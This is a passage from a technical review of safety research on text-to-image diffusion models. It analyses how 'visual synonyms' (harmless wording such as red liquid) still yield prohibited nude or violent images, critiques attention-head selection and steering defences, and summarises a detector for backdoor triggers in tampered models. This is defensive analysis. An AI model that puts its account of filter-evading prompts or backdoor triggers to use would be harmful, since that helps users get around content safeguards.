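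A high cosine between activations can be misleading because many layers have a large component that is the same for every prompt. Suppose this common part has length 3, and each of two prompts adds its own part of length 1, orthogonal to the other's and to the common part. The cosine is then 0.9, although the prompts are unrelated. Subtracting the average activation over many benign prompts would remove the common part. Alternatively, researchers can measure how much more similar a prompt is to the anchor than benign prompts are.

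An anchor also covers only one version of the prohibited content. A low score may mean the image is harmless, or that it shows the prohibited thing in a different pose, style or setting. Using several anchors and seeds would help distinguish these cases.

### Noise directions at the same latent

A second run isn't always necessary. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, compare what two texts would do to the same latent. At each step they compute the prompt's noise direction:

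d(prompt) = ê(with prompt) − ê(without prompt)

The system computes a direction for the prompt and for each unsafe concept on a list, using the latent of the generation in progress. The risk score is the cosine between the prompt's direction and the concept's direction, averaged over the first 10 of 50 steps. If the list contains several concepts, the score is the highest of their averages. The system uses the score to decide how strongly to steer the remaining steps.

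This design removes much of the problem with seeds, because both directions start from the same latent and the subtraction cancels whatever the two predictions have in common. By the formula for the clean-image estimate, adding the prompt changes the estimate by −√((1 − a)/a) times the noise direction. The multiplier is the same for the prompt and the concept, so it doesn't affect the cosine. The risk score therefore measures whether the prompt and the unsafe concept would change the estimated image in the same way.

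The cosine does not measure how large the changes are, so a prompt that barely moves the picture towards nudity can score as high as one that moves it strongly. The baseline is also uncertain. Two random directions in 16,384 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but real noise directions are not random. A harmless portrait and a nude both require a human figure, so some overlap is normal, and hard negatives should show how much.

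Yu and Moon justify the score by intuition and test it as part of their complete steering method, without separately measuring how well it predicts which images a detector will flag. Computing the score takes an additional prediction per concept at each of the ten steps. FLUX.1-dev's standard loop makes no separate prediction without the prompt, so the method would need a substitute for that prediction.

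### Distance between paired runs

Researchers can also measure how far apart two runs are, usually with the mean squared difference, which subtracts matching entries, squares the results and averages them. Han and Lee keep their safety corrections small by using the squared distance between the corrected latent and the one the uncorrected update would have produced.

A distance late in the run combines two effects: what the text is doing now, and what earlier differences have grown into. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, derive a limit on this growth. They consider two runs that start from the same latent and use the same time steps. If the velocity predictions of the two systems differ by at most η at each point on the first run's path, the final distance between the runs is at most

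η · (e^(LT) − 1) / L

T is the total time, and L describes how sharply the reference system's prediction changes when the latent changes. With T = 1, the limit is 1.7η for L = 1 and 29η for L = 5. The actual distance can be far smaller, but the formula shows why two runs can end far apart even though the texts never cause a large difference at any single step.

Gong and colleagues compare velocities at the same latent to isolate the immediate effect of the text. They use pairs of prompts that share people, objects and setting, but one prompt describes a harmful action and the other a harmless one. Their training objective compares both the size and direction of the velocity change, so a correction in the right direction still counts as an error if it is too weak.

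### What to expect if only the finished pictures differ

A similarity curve is easier to interpret when compared with the curve we would expect if nothing interesting happened during denoising. The following idealised calculation of that baseline assumes that each run moves toward a fixed final image, x, and that every latent is exactly the training mixture, √a · x + √(1 − a) · e, of that image and the starting noise, e.

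Suppose that the image part x and the noise part e both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that they are unrelated. Two runs lead to images x₁ and x₂ whose correlation is r. Multiplying out the two mixtures leaves only the image-with-image and noise-with-noise terms. The cosine between the latents is therefore

- a · r + (1 − a) if the runs share their noise
- a · r if their noise is independent

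Take a pair of runs whose final images have little in common (r = 0.2) and a pair whose final images are very similar (r = 0.8):

| a | Shared noise, r = 0.2 | Shared noise, r = 0.8 | Independent noise, r = 0.2 | Independent noise, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
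| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

With shared noise, the curves for both pairs start close to 1 and separate late. The gap between them is 0.6 × a, so on Stable Diffusion 1's schedule it has reached less than a third of its final size by the halfway point. In this calculation, the final images differ by the same amount throughout, and the noise hides that difference early on. The curves could be misread as showing that the model treats the two pairs alike at first and distinguishes them later.

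Similarity falls over time when the two runs share a seed and rises when they start from different noise. In the second case, a rising similarity to an anchor is therefore not evidence of convergence.

Distances have the same weakness. When two runs share the same noise, the mean squared difference between their latents is 2a(1 − r). For r = 0.2, it grows from 0.08 at a = 0.05 to 1.52 at a = 0.95, even though the runs' final images do not change.

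Real trajectories are less simple because the clean-image estimate changes during the run. Still, in *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than 99% of the variance along a trajectory lay on one straight line in every model they examined, across models that generate images, audio, text and three-dimensional shapes. Their mathematical model, which treats the data as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, also splits each path into a straight part that depends only on the starting noise and a small correction.

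The trajectories of unrelated images also have nearly the same shape once they are rotated to line up. For the image model, the Gaussian calculation had an error of 0.56 before rotation and 0.11 after, on a scale where a straight-line prediction has an error of 1. An earlier study by the same group, *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025), found that trajectories had a regular shape regardless of content in several image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 with text prompts.

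Two trajectories with the same shape needn't lead to similar pictures. Chen and colleagues point out that the small deviation from the straight line contains the information about how structure emerges. A measure that adds up the whole path will mostly capture the straight-line part, which makes up the other 99%.

### Rescaling between benign and explicit

One way to remove the effect of a is to express each score relative to two reference groups. Huang and colleagues set the average similarity of benign prompts to 0 and that of explicit prompts to 1 at every step:

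rescaled score = (S − S(benign)) / (S(explicit) − S(benign))

In the idealised calculation, if the benign, explicit and tested images have correlations of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 with the anchor image, the numerator is a × 0.4 and the denominator is a × 0.6. The a cancels, as do the terms for shared noise, so the score is 0.67 at every step. The rescaled curve would therefore be flat if only the finished pictures mattered and the mixture were exact.

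The curve that Huang and colleagues report for visual synonyms starts near the benign level and rises. That makes it more informative than a raw similarity curve, but its early part is more sensitive to small errors. At a = 0.05, the denominator is only 0.03, so an error of 0.01 in S moves the score by about 0.33. At a = 0.95, the same error moves it by less than 0.02. Averaging over prompts reduces the error slowly. If individual similarities have a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of 100 prompts still has a standard error of 0.005, enough to shift the early score by 0.17. The two reference averages add further error.

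A curve can also rise when denoising is heading toward the same picture throughout, because the broad layout settles before the fine detail. Suppose the finished picture has the layout of a benign scene but the textures of a violent one. Early similarities would mainly reflect the layout and later ones the textures, so the rescaled score could rise. The idealised calculation doesn't capture this effect because it uses one correlation for all levels of detail. With activations, the cancellation is also no longer exact, because the backbone doesn't process image and noise separately.

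A direct check is to run pairs of harmless prompts with the same settings, choosing pairs whose finished images are as similar to each other as the suspect prompt's image is to the anchor's. If their curves rise in the same way, the rise is not specific to unsafe content.

### Change from one step to the next

The remaining comparison stays within a single run and measures how much a record changes between neighbouring steps. For latents, the idealised mixture again predicts the answer. If a and a′ are the image shares at two neighbouring steps, the mean squared difference is

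2 · [1 − √(a · a′) − √((1 − a)(1 − a′))]

Neither the prompt nor the picture appears in this formula. Every generation on the same schedule would have the same curve.

Work on faster generation supports this. *MagCache* (2025) reports that the ratio between the sizes of successive updates is so consistent across prompts and models that one calibration run is enough. *SenCache* (2026) offers an explanation: the prompt stays fixed during a run, so the change between steps comes from changes in the latent and the timestep, although the prompt still affects where the latent moves.

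In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues measured such changes for 1,000 benign prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the mean squared difference for latents and predicted noise, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for cross-attention weights. This divergence is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they differ more. Each type of record had a characteristic curve over time, and the curves for single prompts closely matched the average. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, another transformer-based model, showed similar patterns.

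Li and colleagues measured the match with cosine similarity and with Pearson correlation, which compares how two curves rise and fall around their averages. Cosine similarity is weaker evidence because changes are never negative, and any two positive curves have a fairly high cosine. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 but a Pearson correlation of −1, because one rises as the other falls. For latents, the schedule alone could produce most of the agreement. The predicted noise is more revealing because it wouldn't change at all in the idealised case, so any change means that the backbone has revised its prediction.

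One method detects prompts that contain the trigger of a tampered model. It summarizes each denoising step with statistics such as how concentrated the attention is and how much coarse and fine detail the latent contains. A small neural network, trained only on benign runs, predicts how these statistics will change at the next step. The detector averages the prediction error over short windows of steps and flags a prompt if the highest average exceeds a threshold set from benign runs.

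Li and colleagues tested the detector against five kinds of tampering, each with 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 that contained the trigger. It classified 97% to 99% of prompts correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and did about as well on Stable Diffusion XL. Against one kind of tampering on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it classified 91% correctly. Triggers would be much rarer in practice than in this test. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the detector wrongly flagged 2% of benign prompts, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

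The detector looks for abnormal changes at each step, regardless of what the image shows. A visual synonym given to an untampered model may produce a prohibited image through normal changes, but Li and colleagues didn't test such prompts. For each kind of tampering, they compared 500 prompts with and without a trigger and found clear differences between the paired trajectories. But the trigger also changes the final image, so some difference would appear even if the changes at each step were normal.

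Their tests of single components show how much depends on the choice of record. With one kind of tampering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where guessing would be right half the time, the accuracy was:

| Records used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 58.7% |
| Latent | 59.5% |
| Attention | 63.5% |
| Latent and predicted noise | 73.6% |
| Attention and predicted noise | 84.5% |
| Attention and latent | 89.8% |
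| All three | 99.0% |

No single record gave accuracy much better than guessing. The choice of sampler mattered far less, and accuracy stayed between 97.7% and 99.0% across four samplers, including DDPM, which adds noise during sampling.

The detector worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50 and worst on steps 1 to 15. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger has had too little effect in the early steps, and that benign runs vary so much in the late steps that they partly hide its effect.

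## The visual-synonym experiment: from harmless wording to prohibited image

In *AEGIS*, published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to explain how a visual synonym produces a prohibited image. They tracked the backbone's activations across the denoising steps, then looked for the layers and attention heads that best separate visual synonyms from benign prompts. They concluded that image generation from a visual synonym starts like that from a harmless prompt and turns towards the prohibited content partway through, and that a small share of the attention heads is mainly responsible. Most of the analysis uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and covers two concepts, nudity and bloody violence.

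### Three prompts and two conditions

Huang and colleagues define a visual synonym with a set of three prompts. The explicit prompt names the prohibited thing, such as blood. The visual synonym replaces it with something harmless that looks similar, such as a red liquid. The benign control is nearly identical to the synonym but describes something that doesn't look like the prohibited thing, such as a liquid of a different colour.

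A visual synonym has to meet one condition on its text and one on its picture. The text encoder must place it closer to the benign control than to the explicit prompt:

cos(E(synonym), E(benign)) − cos(E(synonym), E(explicit)) ≥ δ

E gives the text encoder's vector for a whole prompt, and δ is a positive number that sets the smallest acceptable gap. If the synonym has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the control and 0.70 with the explicit prompt, the gap is 0.15, and the synonym passes for any δ up to 0.15. The synonym's image must also move away from the control's image and towards the explicit prompt's. Huang and colleagues state this image condition in words, without a threshold.

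The paper doesn't report checking whether its test prompts meet the text condition. It gives no value for δ, no measured similarities, and no step for removing prompts that fail. It also describes no matched controls for the test prompts, and the formula can't be computed without them. Much of the argument rests on the text condition. If the encoder already places a synonym close to the explicit prompt, the prohibited meaning is present before the first denoising step and doesn't have to emerge later.

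That could easily happen with CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so it may give two phrases similar vectors because the things they describe look alike. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that encoders trained in CLIP's way are worse at understanding general text than encoders trained on text alone, but better at associating words with the appearance of what they describe. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) similarly reports that including images in training helps an encoder with text-only tasks that require visual reasoning, such as those that depend on an object's usual colour or shape. An encoder like CLIP may therefore place "red liquid" closer to "blood" than a human reader would expect from the words.

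It is also unclear how large the gap should be. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) describes a "text clustering effect", in which CLIP's text vectors lie close together and far from its image vectors. What all text vectors share raises both cosines in the formula and shrinks the difference between them. A useful δ would have to be larger than the gaps that occur by chance among unrelated prompts.

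The threshold may not carry over to other models either. *Keep It CALM* (2026) compared unsafe, "safety-adjacent" and ordinary benign prompts in three text encoders. A projection based on the unsafe prompts changed those prompts' vectors the most in all three, but the size of the effect varied. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 use different encoders from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the threshold would need to be checked separately for each.

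The formula uses one vector per prompt, but the backbone of Stable Diffusion receives one vector per token. Even if the check succeeded, two prompts could have similar overall vectors and still differ in the one word that determines what the model draws.

### The prompts behind the measurements

| Prompts | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Visual synonyms, training set | 60 per concept | Finding the layers and heads |
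| Visual synonyms, test set | 89 for nudity, 121 for violence | Testing |
| Explicit prompts from I2P | 300 per concept | Comparison and testing |
| Benign prompts written by GPT-4o | 200 | Comparison, with 60 used to train each regression |

Huang and colleagues inspected the synonyms by hand to make sure that the training and test sets did not overlap.

Huang and colleagues got the 200 benign prompts in the table by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for diverse and straightforward descriptions that Stable Diffusion would draw well. These are not the matched controls from the definition, which each differ from their synonym in one detail. The benign prompts can differ from the synonyms in subject, setting, style and length, and nobody chose them to resemble blood or bare skin. When the synonyms behave differently from these prompts, any of those differences could be the cause.

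"Explicit" is also a loose description, because some I2P prompts don't mention inappropriate content, as Schramowski and colleagues point out. Huang and colleagues kept only prompts that, by the dataset's estimate, give inappropriate images at least half the time, but the violence prompts had an unsafe rate of only 13% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Delayed convergence

The anchor prompt for each concept is one short sentence requesting a photo of a nude person or of a bloody, violent scene. For every other prompt, Huang and colleagues compute the similarity S(l, t) between its activation and the anchor's at each layer l and denoising step t. Each run has its own latent, so the two activations come from different prompts and different partly denoised images.

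On the rescaled score, where 0 is the benign average and 1 is the explicit average, the curve for visual synonyms starts close to 0 and begins to rise towards 1 at intermediate steps. Huang and colleagues call this delayed convergence, but they don't say at which step the rise begins.

The rise is better supported than the flat start, because small errors distort the rescaled score most in the early steps. A slight difference between a synonym and the benign prompts could be hard to detect there.

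For violence, a curve that approaches 1 also isn't evidence that the picture has become as violent as the anchor's. A score of 1 means that a run resembles the anchor's run as much as the average I2P prompt's run does, and most of those I2P prompts gave images that the classifier didn't flag.

Huang and colleagues specify a guidance scale of 7.5, but not whether the tested prompt and the anchor start from the same noise. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the starting noise strongly affects colours and poses in the final image, regardless of the prompt. If the runs share their noise, every prompt will resemble the anchor somewhat more, though subtracting the benign average should cancel much of this. If they start from different noise, accidental matches in colour or pose will add scatter to the scores. The scatter would be worst if all the prompts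 were compared with a single anchor run, because any peculiarity of that run would affect every score.

For an exact comparison, researchers have to reuse the same starting latent for the prompt and the anchor. Using one seed for the whole experiment does not guarantee that the runs start from the same noise. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) defines a seed as an index to a reproducible list of starting latents, and each prompt can receive a different latent from that list.

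### From layers to heads

High similarity to the anchor doesn't by itself identify the layers that matter, because a harmless picture may share colours and textures with the anchor's. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the similarities that best predict which group a prompt belongs to. They use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the similarities into a probability:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η₀ + Σ η(l, t) · S(l, t))))

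The weights η are chosen to minimise

Σ [−y · log ŷ − (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)] + λ · Σ |η(l, t)|

The first sum runs over prompts and penalises wrong predictions. The second runs over layers and steps and penalises every weight in proportion to its size. This second penalty, the lasso or L1 penalty, pushes most weights to zero or close to it, so only the most useful similarities keep a substantial weight.

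The label y is 1 for a visual synonym and 0 for a benign prompt, regardless of what the image shows. If the training prompts behaved like the test prompts, whose unsafe rate for violence was 65%, about a third of the violence examples labelled unsafe produced images that the classifier marked safe. The mismatch would be far greater for the separate regression on explicit violence prompts. The regression can therefore give weight to any feature that distinguishes the wording or usual scenery of the two groups, even if it has little to do with blood.

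The search has two stages:

1. Huang and colleagues fit the regression to the similarities of all convolution, feedforward and attention layers at every step. They add up the absolute weights for each layer over the 50 steps and keep the top 5% of layers.
2. They split the attention layers among these into heads, compare each head's contribution with the same head's contribution in the anchor run, and fit a second regression. They then rank the heads and select the top 9% for nudity and the top 11% for violence.

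Huang and colleagues describe the ranking inconsistently. The pseudocode sums absolute weights, while the text refers to the heads with the highest positive weights. A large negative weight means that similarity to the anchor suggests a benign prompt, so ranking by absolute weight could select a head that does the opposite of what they want.

### Late layers and late steps

For violence, Huang and colleagues fitted one layer-level regression to the synonyms and another to the explicit prompts. The large weights are spread across the early layers for explicit prompts but concentrated in deep cross-attention layers for synonyms. In a similar map for nudity synonyms, the large weights are in the middle of the U-Net and in its second half, where the network increases the picture's resolution again.

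"Deep" refers to a layer's position in the backbone, while "delayed" convergence refers to the denoising steps. The whole backbone runs at every step, so a deep layer is already active at step one. Neither finding implies the other.

Cross-attention is a plausible place for harmless wording to start producing a prohibited image. In Stable Diffusion, the encoded prompt fixes a cross-attention head's keys and values for the whole run, and only the queries change as the image develops. If a head's output moves closer to the anchor's, either the new queries must be weighting the same values differently or the anchor's own output must have changed. This reasoning doesn't apply to FLUX.1's joint attention.

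The weights show which similarities helped the regression sort the prompts, not how strongly each layer responded to prohibited content. A layer can respond strongly and still get a weight near zero if another layer provides the same information.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) review this weakness in *A Stable Lasso*. When an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to distinguish them, however much data is available. In the simplest case, two layers have identical similarities. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4 then give the same predictions and the same penalty, so nothing in the data favours one layer over the other. Similarities at neighbouring steps and layers are probably highly correlated, since each activation is computed from the one before.

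Adding up the weights over all steps means it no longer matters which of several neighbouring steps received the weight, but the problem remains for neighbouring layers. Some of the contrast between early layers for explicit prompts and deep layers for synonyms could therefore be arbitrary. Huang and colleagues could test this by refitting both regressions on random subsets of the prompts and counting how often each layer is selected. Nouraie and colleagues caution that repeated subsampling doesn't fully fix the problem, because the selections are split among correlated variables.

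The scale of the similarities also matters. Nouraie and colleagues follow the standard practice of giving every variable the same spread before fitting a lasso, but Huang and colleagues mention no such step. Without it, a head whose similarities range only from 0.90 to 0.92 needs a much larger weight to have the same effect as one whose similarities range from 0.1 to 0.6, so the lasso penalizes it more.

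### How concentrated are the heads?

About 10% of the heads account for nearly 70% of the attribution, measured as the sum of absolute weights. Huang and colleagues call them "semantic-injecting heads" and treat them as the bottleneck through which prohibited content enters the image.

Part of this concentration comes from the method. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly a hundred layers of the kinds Huang and colleagues examined, so with 50 steps the first regression has about 5,000 similarities as inputs and only 120 training prompts. *An Efficient Elastic Net with Regression Coefficients Method for Variable Selection* notes that when variables outnumber samples, the lasso selects at most as many variables as there are samples, which here would be 120. This limit applies to an exact solution of the linear version. Huang and colleagues used an approximate optimiser, which tends to leave tiny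 weights instead of exact zeros, but the penalty still favours a sparse result whether or not the model works that way.

The 10% is also ambiguous, because it could be a share of all the model's heads or only of the candidates that reach the second regression. The top 5% of a hundred layers is five, and if all five are attention layers with eight heads each, 40 of the model's 256 heads are candidates. Ten per cent of all the heads is about 26, nearly two-thirds of the candidates, so 70% of the attribution falling on them would show hardly any concentration. If the figure means 10% of the candidates, about four heads carry that 70%, and the concentration is strong. Huang and colleagues write of "total heads", which suggests the first reading, and on that reading most heads have no weight because the first stage had already excluded them.

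In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found even stronger concentration for ordinary objects. For each of the 1,368 heads in FLUX.1-dev, they measured how strongly positions in the image attended to the word for a given object, averaging over the most responsive 5% of positions. They used no regression or sparsity penalty. Across 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of object, the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total. It is therefore plausible that a few heads matter most for blood or nudity, but this would not distinguish prohibited content from ordinary objects.

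Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such heads affect the picture. They took an explicit prompt for nudity and blocked attention to the word "nude" in selected heads. Blocking it in the 5% of heads most sensitive to the word removed the nudity from their example, while blocking it in the 99% least sensitive did not. This is direct causal evidence, but it comes from example pictures, without a measurement of how often blocking works. The test also requires a word to block, and a visual synonym has no single word that names the prohibited thing.

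The selected heads may handle something more general than nudity or violence. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ranked the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1 by their relevance to 34 visual concepts, including colour, material and animals. In one example, a copper object lost its copper look once they had weakened the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, the object kept its copper look until they had weakened 71. A head that separates pictures of red liquid from varied harmless pictures could likewise handle colour or material in any picture.

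Huang and colleagues repeat the whole search for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev rather than assuming that the same heads matter in every model. They report that it again selects a small subset of heads in FLUX.1, which shows that the procedure works on other backbones. Finding a small subset is weak evidence that the models share a mechanism, because the lasso favours small subsets.

### The peak-activation test

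To check the selected heads, Huang and colleagues looked at the generations to which each one responded most strongly. They mixed the benign prompts with visual synonyms in one test and with explicit prompts in another. For each head, they ranked the generations by the highest similarity to the anchor at any step and took the top 20. Five heads gave 100 peaks. They did this for the five highest-ranked heads and for five random ones, and counted how many peaks came from unsafe generations:

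| | Synonyms, top five heads | Synonyms, random heads | Explicit prompts, top five heads | Explicit prompts, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 96 | 19 | 100 | 56 |
| Nudity | 100 | 9 | 100 | 63 |

"Unsafe" in this test most likely refers to the type of prompt again. Huang and colleagues don't give the sizes of the mixtures, but if they used all 300 explicit and 200 benign prompts, 60% of the generations came from explicit prompts. A head that ranked the generations at random would have about 60 peaks from that group, close to the 56 and 63 in the table. If "unsafe" meant that the classifier had flagged the image, the violence mixture would have contained about 39 unsafe images out of 500, and random heads should have had about eight peaks from unsafe images.

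The results for explicit prompts are more persuasive than those for synonyms, even though the contrast with random heads is smaller. Huang and colleagues chose heads that separated synonyms from benign prompts, so a high score on synonyms is expected, especially if the test reused any training prompts, which is unclear from the description. They did not use explicit prompts to choose the heads. A score of 100 on these prompts, compared with about 60 expected by chance, shows that the heads respond to something that synonyms and explicit prompts share and the benign prompts mostly lack.

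The 100 peaks behind each figure come from between 20 and 100 different pictures, because all five heads could have selected the same 20 generations, so the peaks can't be counted as independent results. The test also covers only the top of each ranking. A head could rank 20 synonyms first and still mix the remaining ones with benign prompts.

Huang and colleagues partly address this by plotting the full range of similarities for the three highest-ranked heads for each concept. Synonyms, explicit prompts and a set of adversarial prompts all score higher than benign prompts, although the regression that selected the heads was fitted only on synonyms and benign prompts. In their attention maps, the selected heads focus on the areas where blood or exposed skin appears, while random heads focus on the background. These maps are only a few examples, and a head that responded to any red liquid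 would also focus on the blood.

### Which latent the anchor uses

The defence that Huang and colleagues build on these heads computes the anchor's activation differently from their analysis. In the analysis, the activation comes from the anchor's own run, with its own latent. In the pseudocode for the defence, the head processes the latent of the generation in progress with the anchor's text. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the result can be stored and reused for other generations, but this would not be exact because a new generation has a different latent.

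Using a single latent isolates how the two texts would change the same picture, as the noise directions in *SP-Guard* do. With separate runs, the similarity also depends on how much the two unfinished pictures already resemble each other, so it can rise even if the head's responses to the two texts differ as much as they did at the start. Huang and colleagues report delayed convergence only for separate runs. Repeating the measurement with a single latent would show whether the head's response to the wording changes during denoising or the rise comes from the pictures' growing resemblance.

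## Does the trajectory show more than visual resemblance?

Visual resemblance alone can explain delayed convergence. Two finished pictures that closely match in layout and colour have similar final latents, because the decoder makes each picture from its latent. The latents a few steps earlier are almost finished, and the backbone computes its activations from them. Late activations should therefore be similar whenever the pictures are, whatever the prompts mean. If so, a similarity curve that climbs towards the anchor provides no more information than comparing the finished pictures.

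The definition of a visual synonym strengthens this objection. Huang and colleagues require its text to be far from the explicit prompt and its image to be close to the explicit prompt's image. The first condition makes similarity likely to start low, and the second makes it almost certain to end high. Any curve that does both has to rise in between.

The trajectory would show more than visual resemblance if it could be used to distinguish prohibited pictures from harmless ones that look the same. The visual-synonym experiment doesn't test this directly, but several of its results are relevant.

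### How resemblance alone can produce a late rise

In the simplest form of the resemblance explanation, every run heads for a fixed picture. The rescaled score should then stay flat if the researcher records only the noisy latent. The curve for visual synonyms rises, which is some evidence against this simple form.

But layout settles before texture, and activations don't necessarily follow the formula for latents. A synonym that shares only texture with the prohibited picture could therefore still produce a rise.

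An idealised example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a tenth of the latent's numbers describe the layout and the rest describe the texture, with half of the picture's total variance in each group. The synonym's layout is no closer to the anchor's than a benign prompt's is, but its texture is as close as an explicit prompt's. Instead of the raw latent, the researcher records the best possible clean-image estimate. For numbers with variance s, the estimate recovers this share of the image:

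a · s / (a · s + 1 − a)

Here a is again the image's share of the latent's variance, and s is 5 for the layout and 0.56 for the texture. The rescaled score equals the texture's share of the total signal. Each recovered share counts twice, once for each of the two runs in the comparison, so it enters the score squared:

| a | Layout recovered | Texture recovered | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
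| 0.05 | 21% | 3% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 63% | 16% | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 63% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 91% | 0.46 |

On Stable Diffusion 1's noise schedule, the score would stay below 0.1 for the first half of the run and then climb. Each run's target image never changes, but the late climb looks like delayed convergence.

The score in this example levels off at 0.5 because the synonym doesn't share the anchor's layout. The score would be closer to 1 with a layer that responds mainly to texture. The shape of the curve therefore can't establish whether the trajectory shows more than visual resemblance.

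### What the experiment compared

Huang and colleagues illustrate their definition by contrasting red paint with blue paint. This pair keeps the object the same and changes the colour, which is what makes paint look like blood. If the run for red paint ends closer to the anchor's than the run for blue paint does, visual resemblance is enough to explain it. A more useful control would be red and plainly harmless, such as ketchup. The paper's opening figure uses ketchup as its benign example, but the curve doesn't show how the synonyms compare with images like that. Its benign prompts are varied, and any run that produced a large red patch might stand out against them.

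The synonym prompts have a different problem, because the rewriting replaced only the words a language model flagged as unsafe and could leave the rest of a harmful sentence unchanged. One violence prompt behind the paper's figures still describes an injured person in a threatening scene, so its image could show violence even if all the red stains were paint.

For a prompt like that, the convergence may come partly from the remaining wording. The prompt already mentions an injury, so the model doesn't need colour to get from a harmless description to a violent picture. The test set may therefore mix prompts whose pictures merely look prohibited with prompts that describe a prohibited scene in milder words, and an average curve can't separate the two.

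The attention maps have a similar weakness. They show the selected heads focusing on exposed skin, but the prompt listed for the nudity example is an explicit request for nudity, so that map can't show how the heads respond to harmless wording.

### Hard negatives

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for safe descriptions, such as a chef chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin in beige shapewear, that share visual features with prohibited content. They used five of these hard negatives per concept, but only to test their defence, which steers the selected heads away from the anchor.

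Their measure was the CLIP score, which is based on the similarity between the CLIP vectors of a picture and its prompt. A higher score means a better match:

| | Nudity lookalikes | Violence lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | 33.12 | 33.26 |
| With the selected heads steered | 35.32 | 34.77 |
| Range for the other defences tested | 30.73–33.97 | 30.56–33.43 |

Assuming that both sets of pictures used the same seeds, the rise of 1.5 to 2.2 points from a score near 33 means that steering changed the pictures of harmless lookalikes. Huang and colleagues, however, take the high scores as evidence that their defence distinguishes these lookalikes from prohibited content.

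The selected heads therefore seem to respond to harmless lookalikes too, as the resemblance explanation predicts. Even a weak response would trigger the full correction, which applies once a head's similarity to the anchor passes 0.01. The changes may have been improvements, for example if steering removed bare skin that the prompt hadn't asked for. With only five prompts per concept, the rise could also be chance. On 1,000 ordinary captions, the same steering slightly lowered the CLIP score, from 30.85 to 30.21 for nudity and to 30.66 for violence.

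The CLIP score also can't show whether the heads respond to tomatoes as they do to blood. A direct test would be to add hard negatives, such as the tomatoes, to the paper's plot of the top heads' similarities to the anchor. If the tomatoes scored as high as the blood, the heads would be responding to appearance, but resemblance would be a much poorer explanation if they scored like the other benign prompts.

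### Steering random heads

Steering offers another kind of evidence, because if changing a few heads removes prohibited content, those heads might produce it. To check this, Huang and colleagues applied the same correction to randomly chosen heads. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better.

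| | Unsafe rate on visual synonyms | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, nudity | 98% | 68.6 | 30.85 |
| Selected heads, nudity | 3% | 69.0 | 30.21 |
| Random heads, nudity | 0% | 260.1 | 22.12 |
| No steering, violence | 65% | 68.6 | 30.85 |
| Selected heads, violence | 0% | 66.7 | 30.66 |
| Random heads, violence | 0% | 548.7 | 19.02 |

Using random heads removed at least as much flagged content as using the selected ones, but it ruined the pictures. A detector rarely finds blood or bare skin in a ruined image, as with the garbled pictures that Leng and colleagues studied. The unsafe rate alone is therefore not evidence that the selected heads carry prohibited content.

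The difference in image quality is more interesting, but the selection method may explain it. The correction is several times as large as the head's own output, and it depends on how similar that output is to the anchor's. Many randomly chosen heads probably produce output a little like the anchor's on every prompt, so they would receive a large correction every time. The regression favoured heads whose similarity was low for benign prompts and high for synonyms, so the selected heads would receive much less correction on ordinary captions. A head that responded to any red liquid would behave the same way.

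A fairer control would weaken the correction on the random heads until image quality matched that obtained by correcting the selected heads. If correcting the selected heads still removed far more prohibited content, that would be good evidence that they matter more for that content. Even then, the correction might work by removing a colour or texture that harmless pictures also need.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, report a random control that does less damage. They took 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that describe nearly the same scene and differ in one prohibited detail. The average difference between the two encodings gave them a "safety direction", which they added to the text encoder's output. For comparison, they added a random vector instead. They tested both on the I2P prompts and counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet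 or Q16 flagged it:

| | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, no steering | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Unsafe rate, safety direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
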